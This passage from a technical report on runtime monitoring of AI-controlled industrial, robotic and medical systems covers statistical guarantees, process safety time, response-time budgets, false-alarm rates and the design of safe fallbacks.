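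| Failure probability δ | Trajectories, no shift | Trajectories, shift of δ/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 19 (19 days) | 39 (39 days) |
| 0.01 | 99 (about 3 months) | 199 (about 7 months) |
| 0.001 | 999 (2.7 years) | 1,999 (5.5 years) |
| 0.0001 | 9,999 (27 years) | 19,999 (55 years) |

These are minimum numbers, at which the margin equals the largest error in the set. They also hold only if the plant stays the same while the engineers record the runs, which is unlikely over several years.

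A δ of 0.001 does not place the monitor at the boundary between SIL 2 and SIL 3, because δ is a share of all runs, while the SIL limits apply only to the dangerous ones. If a fraction p of runs would violate the specification, the monitor could wrongly certify up to δ/p of them. With 20 overheating runs in every 1,000, a δ of 0.001 allows the monitor to miss 5% of them, which is in the SIL 1 range. Reaching the 1% limit for SIL 2 would take a δ of 0.0002 and at least 4,999 trajectories. The required δ gets smaller as the AI controller improves. If only one run in 1,000 would overheat, a δ of 0.001 allows the monitor to miss all the overheating runs.

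A simulator could produce 4,999 trajectories quickly, but for the guarantee to hold on the plant, the total variation distance between simulator and plant would have to be smaller than 0.0002. The smallest shift that Zhao and colleagues estimated, after moving a robot's boxes by a centimetre, was about 250 times as large.

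## Whether a warning leaves time to act

A forecast can be right about the real plant and still come too late. If the reactor's monitor predicts overheating 30 seconds ahead but the emergency cooling needs two minutes to work, the reactor overheats anyway. A fixed trip is much simpler than a predictive monitor, so the monitor is worth its complexity only if it gives a usefully earlier warning without too many false alarms.

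### Process safety time

Engineers call the time available to act the process safety time. EEMUA's *Process Safety Time*, a glossary entry from an association of industrial equipment users, uses the IEC 61508 definition, which is the time from a failure in the process or its control system to the hazardous event if the safety function doesn't act. Suppose the reactor's ordinary cooling fails at 90 °C and the temperature then rises by 2 °C a minute. It reaches the 100 °C limit in five minutes, which is the process safety time.

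Not everyone starts the clock at the failure. Akintoye and Harrow (2016), in *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time*, start it at the alarm:

process safety time = (value at the hazard − alarm set point) / rate of change.

Counted from an alarm at 92 °C, the available time is four minutes. *Specifying SIF Response Time* (Dearden, 2022), a briefing note on safety instrumented functions, counts from the trip point instead. The reactor's trip acts at 96 °C, which leaves two minutes. A speaker on Kenexis' *Functional Safety Podcast* reports that a standards group found the official definition of this interval only partly helpful for deciding how fast equipment must respond, and is adding a separate term for that purpose.

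A predictive monitor can't slow the heating, but it can start the response before the trip. This gains at most three minutes, the time between the failure and the trip, unless the monitor can predict the failure itself.

Dearden requires the combined response time of the sensor, logic and valve to be less than the process safety time minus an allowance for error in the trip setting. The plant's own delay must also fit within this limit, because a reactor keeps heating for a while after the valve opens. The table gives illustrative time budgets for the reactor and a robot arm.

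| Stage | Robot arm | Reactor |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | 17 ms, until the next reading | 20 s, until the thermometer catches up |
| Computation and decision | 17 ms | 1 s |
| Actuation | 20 ms, until the brakes engage | 19 s, until the valve is open |
| Plant response | 200 ms, until the arm stops | 80 s, until the temperature stops rising |
| Total | 254 ms | 120 s |

### A robot controlled 60 times a second

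At 60 control steps a second, each step lasts 16.7 milliseconds. Suppose an arm moves towards an obstacle at 1 metre a second, and its brakes can stop it in 200 milliseconds once they engage. The arm travels about 5.4 centimetres before the brakes engage and another 10 while it slows down, so the response must begin at least 15.4 centimetres from the obstacle. Without braking, the arm would cover that distance in about 154 milliseconds, or just over nine steps, so the monitor must predict the collision ten steps ahead.

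The computation must always finish within its step. Wang and colleagues measured 8.8 milliseconds for MORTAR, but that is an average, and a safety function needs a worst-case figure. The OPC Foundation's *safety function response time* even includes delays from errors and failures within the function.

A conventional rule, "brake if anything is within 16 centimetres", meets the same budget without a forecast because the distance is set for an arm that continues straight ahead at full speed. At half that speed, about 5 centimetres are enough, so a rule that adjusts the distance to the arm's speed already avoids many needless stops. A predictive monitor improves on that rule only if it uses further information, such as a sign that the AI controller is about to turn the arm away.

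### A reactor with minutes to spare

Under a common rule of thumb, the equipment should respond within half the process safety time. The reactor's thermometer, logic and valve take 40 of the 120 seconds, so they meet this rule. But the cooling needs the other 80 seconds to work, so the trip will come too late as soon as the valve begins to stick.

Dearden shows that the 50% rule is equivalent to allowing the equipment's response time to grow by 10% of its original value each year for ten years. For sensors and valves in clean fluids, he suggests allowing 2% a year. At 2%, the reactor's equipment would take 48 seconds to respond after ten years, and the trip would have to act at 95.7 °C. At 10%, it would take 80 seconds, and the trip would have to act at 94.7 °C.

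With an accurate three-minute forecast, a monitor would raise the alarm at 94 °C, one minute before the trip at 96 °C. That leaves enough time for an automatic system to cut the heating, but far too little for an operator, who has to detect the problem, understand it, decide what to do and act. Akintoye and Harrow cite an industry guideline that allows operators at least 20 to 30 minutes to respond to a safety alarm. For this reactor, a warning 20 minutes before the limit would have to come 15 minutes before the cooling failed. No forecast based on temperature could give that warning, although a monitor might detect that the cooling pump was wearing out.

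Akintoye and Harrow found the same problem when they simulated a distillation column. In one scenario, a refrigerant valve closed and the gas leaving a compressor heated from 62 °C, past an alarm at 80 °C, to the limit of 120 °C. In this and two other scenarios, the time from alarm to hazard was well below the guideline, so they concluded that the alarms weren't effective as protection layers.

### Looking further ahead

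A longer forecast gives more time to act but is less accurate. In the earlier example, the reactor's error margins were 2 °C for a forecast one minute ahead, 3 °C for two minutes and 4 °C for three. A monitor that allows for these errors must warn when the forecast exceeds 98, 97 or 96 °C respectively. Suppose a run will peak at 97 °C, which is safe, and every forecast of that peak is correct. The monitor still raises a false alarm three minutes ahead, but not one minute ahead.

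Feldman, Harp and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing*, tried to warn a pilot 0.25 seconds before a simulated aircraft exceeded its limit on sideways acceleration. They calibrated the alarm only on runs that became unsafe, so the guarantee limits the share of unsafe runs that get no timely warning, which is much closer to what a safety engineer needs than an average over all runs. With 50 unsafe runs, the lowest miss rate they could guarantee is about 2%. The guarantee doesn't limit false alarms, which become more common as the permitted miss rate falls.

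The main method compared the forecast with examples of safe and unsafe flight. A simpler version, which checked the forecast acceleration against the known limit, did better. This supports predicting the margin to a written requirement when one exists. However, people take roughly a quarter of a second to react to a light, so a warning only that far ahead would leave the pilot almost no time to abort the manoeuvre.

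Some predictions give very little extra warning. *Predictive Varanus* (2026) combines a model of a rover's permitted events with temporal-logic requirements. In the rover tests, it reached its verdicts between zero and two events earlier than it would have without prediction. Checking each event took only 1.84 milliseconds, but a two-event lead is useful only if the events are far enough apart to leave time for a response.

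### Hazard monitors for an artificial pancreas

The most detailed measurements come from medicine and driving. In *Hybrid Knowledge and Data Driven Synthesis of Runtime Monitors for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues built STL monitors for a driving assistant and for artificial pancreas systems, which automatically adjust a diabetic patient's insulin. Each rule describes a situation in which a particular action leads to a hazard within a given time. For example, keeping the insulin rate unchanged is dangerous if blood glucose is below its target and falling while the insulin still active in the body is high and rising.

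Experts wrote the form of the rules, and a program learned the thresholds from simulated runs with injected faults, such as a frozen sensor value. The table shows the results for two patient simulators and one driving simulator. The last column gives the share of hazard-free periods with a false alarm, counting the periods before and after each fault separately.

| Simulator | Average warning time | Missed hazards, per check | False alarms, per check | False alarms, per period |
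|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glucosym, patients | about 100 min | 2% | 1% | 10% |
| T1DS2013, patients | about 100 min | 3% | under 1% | 6% |
| OpenPilot, driving | 2 to 3 s | 5% | under 1% | 4% |

The average lead time of 100 minutes looks sufficient for the artificial pancreas, because injected insulin has its strongest effect after 60 to 90 minutes, but some warnings come later. Zhou and colleagues trained a network to estimate the time remaining. Its average error was 45 minutes, so the patient may have only 55 minutes when it estimates 100.

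Using the same estimates to discard alarms for hazards that seemed far away reduced the false-alarm rate by 44% to 62%. This could also discard a real warning if the network overestimates the time remaining.

Even a low false-alarm rate per check can produce frequent false alarms. The pancreas monitor checks every five minutes, or 288 times a day, so a 1% rate would mean almost three false alarms a day. The driving monitor checks five times a second, so even a 0.1% rate would mean 18 false alarms an hour, though several in a row might count as one.

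Thresholds also had to fit the individual patient. With thresholds learned from other patients, the monitor missed 8% of hazards and raised false alarms on 8% of safe checks. With thresholds fitted to the patient, it missed almost no hazards and raised false alarms on 1% of safe checks. Copying a monitor from one reactor to another would probably cause a similar loss of accuracy.

Zhou and colleagues also tested their monitors on recordings from a six-month clinical trial with 168 patients. The monitors predicted 99.5% of the recorded episodes of very high or low glucose. But their F1 score, which accounts for both missed hazards and false alarms, was 0.86, compared with at least 0.96 in the simulators.

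The rule-based pancreas monitor took 16 microseconds per check on a desktop computer. An LSTM monitor took about 18 milliseconds. That delay makes no difference to a patient, but it is longer than one step of the 60 Hz robot, which lasts about 16.7 milliseconds.

### What industrial tests have measured

Honeywell says its Experion Operations Assistant predicted problems an average of 5 to 10 minutes before the normal alarm in pilots at Chevron and TotalEnergies. Automation World's *Honeywell Releases AI Industrial Operations Technology* (2026) reports this figure without a miss rate or false-alarm rate. If the normal alarm leaves an operator 15 minutes to act, the earlier warning would increase that to between 20 and 25 minutes, which just reaches the guideline. An operator who normally has two minutes would have 7 to 12, which is still below the guideline.

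Independent tests of anomaly detectors, though not of specification monitors, give reason for caution about performance on real plants. Blakely (2026), in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, compared 11 detectors on a simulated chemical process and on recordings from a real sodium test facility, with artificial disturbances added to both. Each detector's false-alarm rate was limited to 0.1%. On the simulator, the classical detectors caught every moderate disturbance of six of the seven types. On the real facility's data, detection rates fell unevenly, and the neural detectors did worst. Blakely also cites Hartung and colleagues' benchmark of 30 methods, in which scores on two pilot plants were far below those usually published for a simulator.

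Detectors that did well on the simulator still tended to rank well on the real plant. Simulator tests may therefore help engineers choose a monitor, but they can't show how often it will catch a real problem.

### How often a warning is right

Even an accurate monitor can give mostly false warnings when violations are rare. Suppose one time window in 1,000 precedes a violation, and the monitor detects 95% of these windows but raises a false alarm in 5% of the others. In 100,000 windows, it gives 95 correct warnings and 4,995 false ones, so about 1.9% of its warnings are correct.

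The table repeats the calculation for other rates, still with 95% detection. The daily figures assume one window a minute.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms a day | Warnings that are right, 1 window in 1,000 dangerous | Warnings that are right, 1 window in 100,000 dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 72 | 1.9% | 0.02% |
| 1% | 14 | 8.7% | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 1.4 | 49% | 0.9% |

If developers improve the AI controller but leave the monitor unchanged, dangerous windows become rarer and a larger share of the warnings is false. Published tests can hide this effect. Between 34% and 40% of Zhou and colleagues' simulations ended in a hazard, far more than any plant would tolerate.

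Requiring two warnings in a row before acting would reduce false alarms. If errors in successive windows were independent, the false-alarm rate would fall from 5% to 0.25% and the detection rate would fall to about 90%. In practice, the same misleading reading often affects both windows, so false alarms would fall by less. For the reactor, waiting another minute for the second warning would also use up the one-minute lead that the three-minute forecast had over the trip.

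*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) proposes a monitor for repeated checking, with a statistical guarantee on false positives and an alarm boundary adapted to a fixed period of operation. This suits a batch process with a known duration, though a stricter boundary may delay some true alarms.

### Acting on warnings that are usually false

An automatic response can still make sense when most warnings are false, if it causes little disruption. When 1.9% of warnings are right, responding to all of them is worthwhile if the harm prevented by a correct one is more than about 54 times the disruption caused by one response, assuming that the response works and is otherwise harmless. Reducing the reactor's heating slightly for a few minutes easily meets this condition, but an emergency shutdown 72 times a day doesn't.

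A sensible design would therefore match the response to the strength of the evidence. *Advancing Machine Learning in Industry 4.0*, a 2024 benchmark for predicting rare events in chemical processes, uses two alarm levels, at predicted probabilities of 20% and 50%. The reactor's monitor could reduce the heating at the first level and hand control to the backup controller at the second, while the fixed trip remained in place.

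Operators have less tolerance for false alarms. A monitor that gives 72 false warnings a day interrupts its operator every 20 minutes on average. Twenty such monitors would together produce ten warnings every ten minutes. IChemE, the chemical engineers' professional body, gives more than ten in ten minutes as an example of an alarm flood, a rate too high for operators to manage effectively.

Time pressure also limits how much risk reduction engineers can credit to an operator. The earlier reactor calculation assumed that the operator fails to respond correctly to one alarm in ten. exida's *Saved by the Bell* (2009) uses the same figure, but only for a trained operator who always watches the process, sees clear signs of the danger and has more than 20 minutes to respond. The British safety regulator HSE, in its guidance *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, treats an alarm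 that reduces risk by more than a factor of ten as a safety instrumented system, with the operator as part of it. A former inspector goes further in Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*, saying that major-hazard safety must not depend on a human response to an alarm at all.

Zhou and colleagues assume that a person will check each warning and suspend the unsafe command, so that false alarms annoy users without endangering them. This is plausible for a patient who has 100 minutes to act, but a driver with two or three seconds can't check the warning and may respond to a false alarm by braking hard on a clear road.

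### When stopping is dangerous

Zhou and colleagues list braking to a halt as a hazard, because a car that stops without reason may be hit from behind. Stopping insulin can also be dangerous if glucose is already high, and switching off the reactor's heater doesn't stop the reaction.

Stopping can also be very expensive. Gerhard Koch of Siemens Energy, which supplies automation for offshore platforms, writes in the trade magazine POWER that operators must shut down and restart pumps, compressors and underground drives in a precise order. He says they can lose up to a week of production through a single mistake. A monitor that shuts down such a platform after a false alarm exposes the crew to the risks of a restart for no benefit.

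Engineers have to design the fallback to a safe state, and the right fallback depends on the fault. If the AI controller behaves erratically, the reactor could switch to a PID controller with a lower temperature target. That would not help if the cooling water had failed, because the PID controller needs it too. Engineers would then need a separate water supply or a chemical that stops the reaction.

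The fallback also determines how far ahead the monitor must predict. If an orderly shutdown takes 15 minutes, a 10-minute warning leaves time only for an emergency stop. Baird and Coogan's requirement of persistent feasibility covers part of this problem, because each plan must end in a set of states where the plant can remain safe indefinitely. But many holding states are safe only while cooling water or battery power lasts, so engineers need to include those supplies in the model.

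Zhou and colleagues propose a second set of STL rules for the response. For each dangerous situation, a rule lists the actions that lead back to safety and a deadline for starting one of them. They leave setting the deadline to people who know the system. At a plant, engineers could time each fallback during planned shutdowns and repeat this as the valves age.
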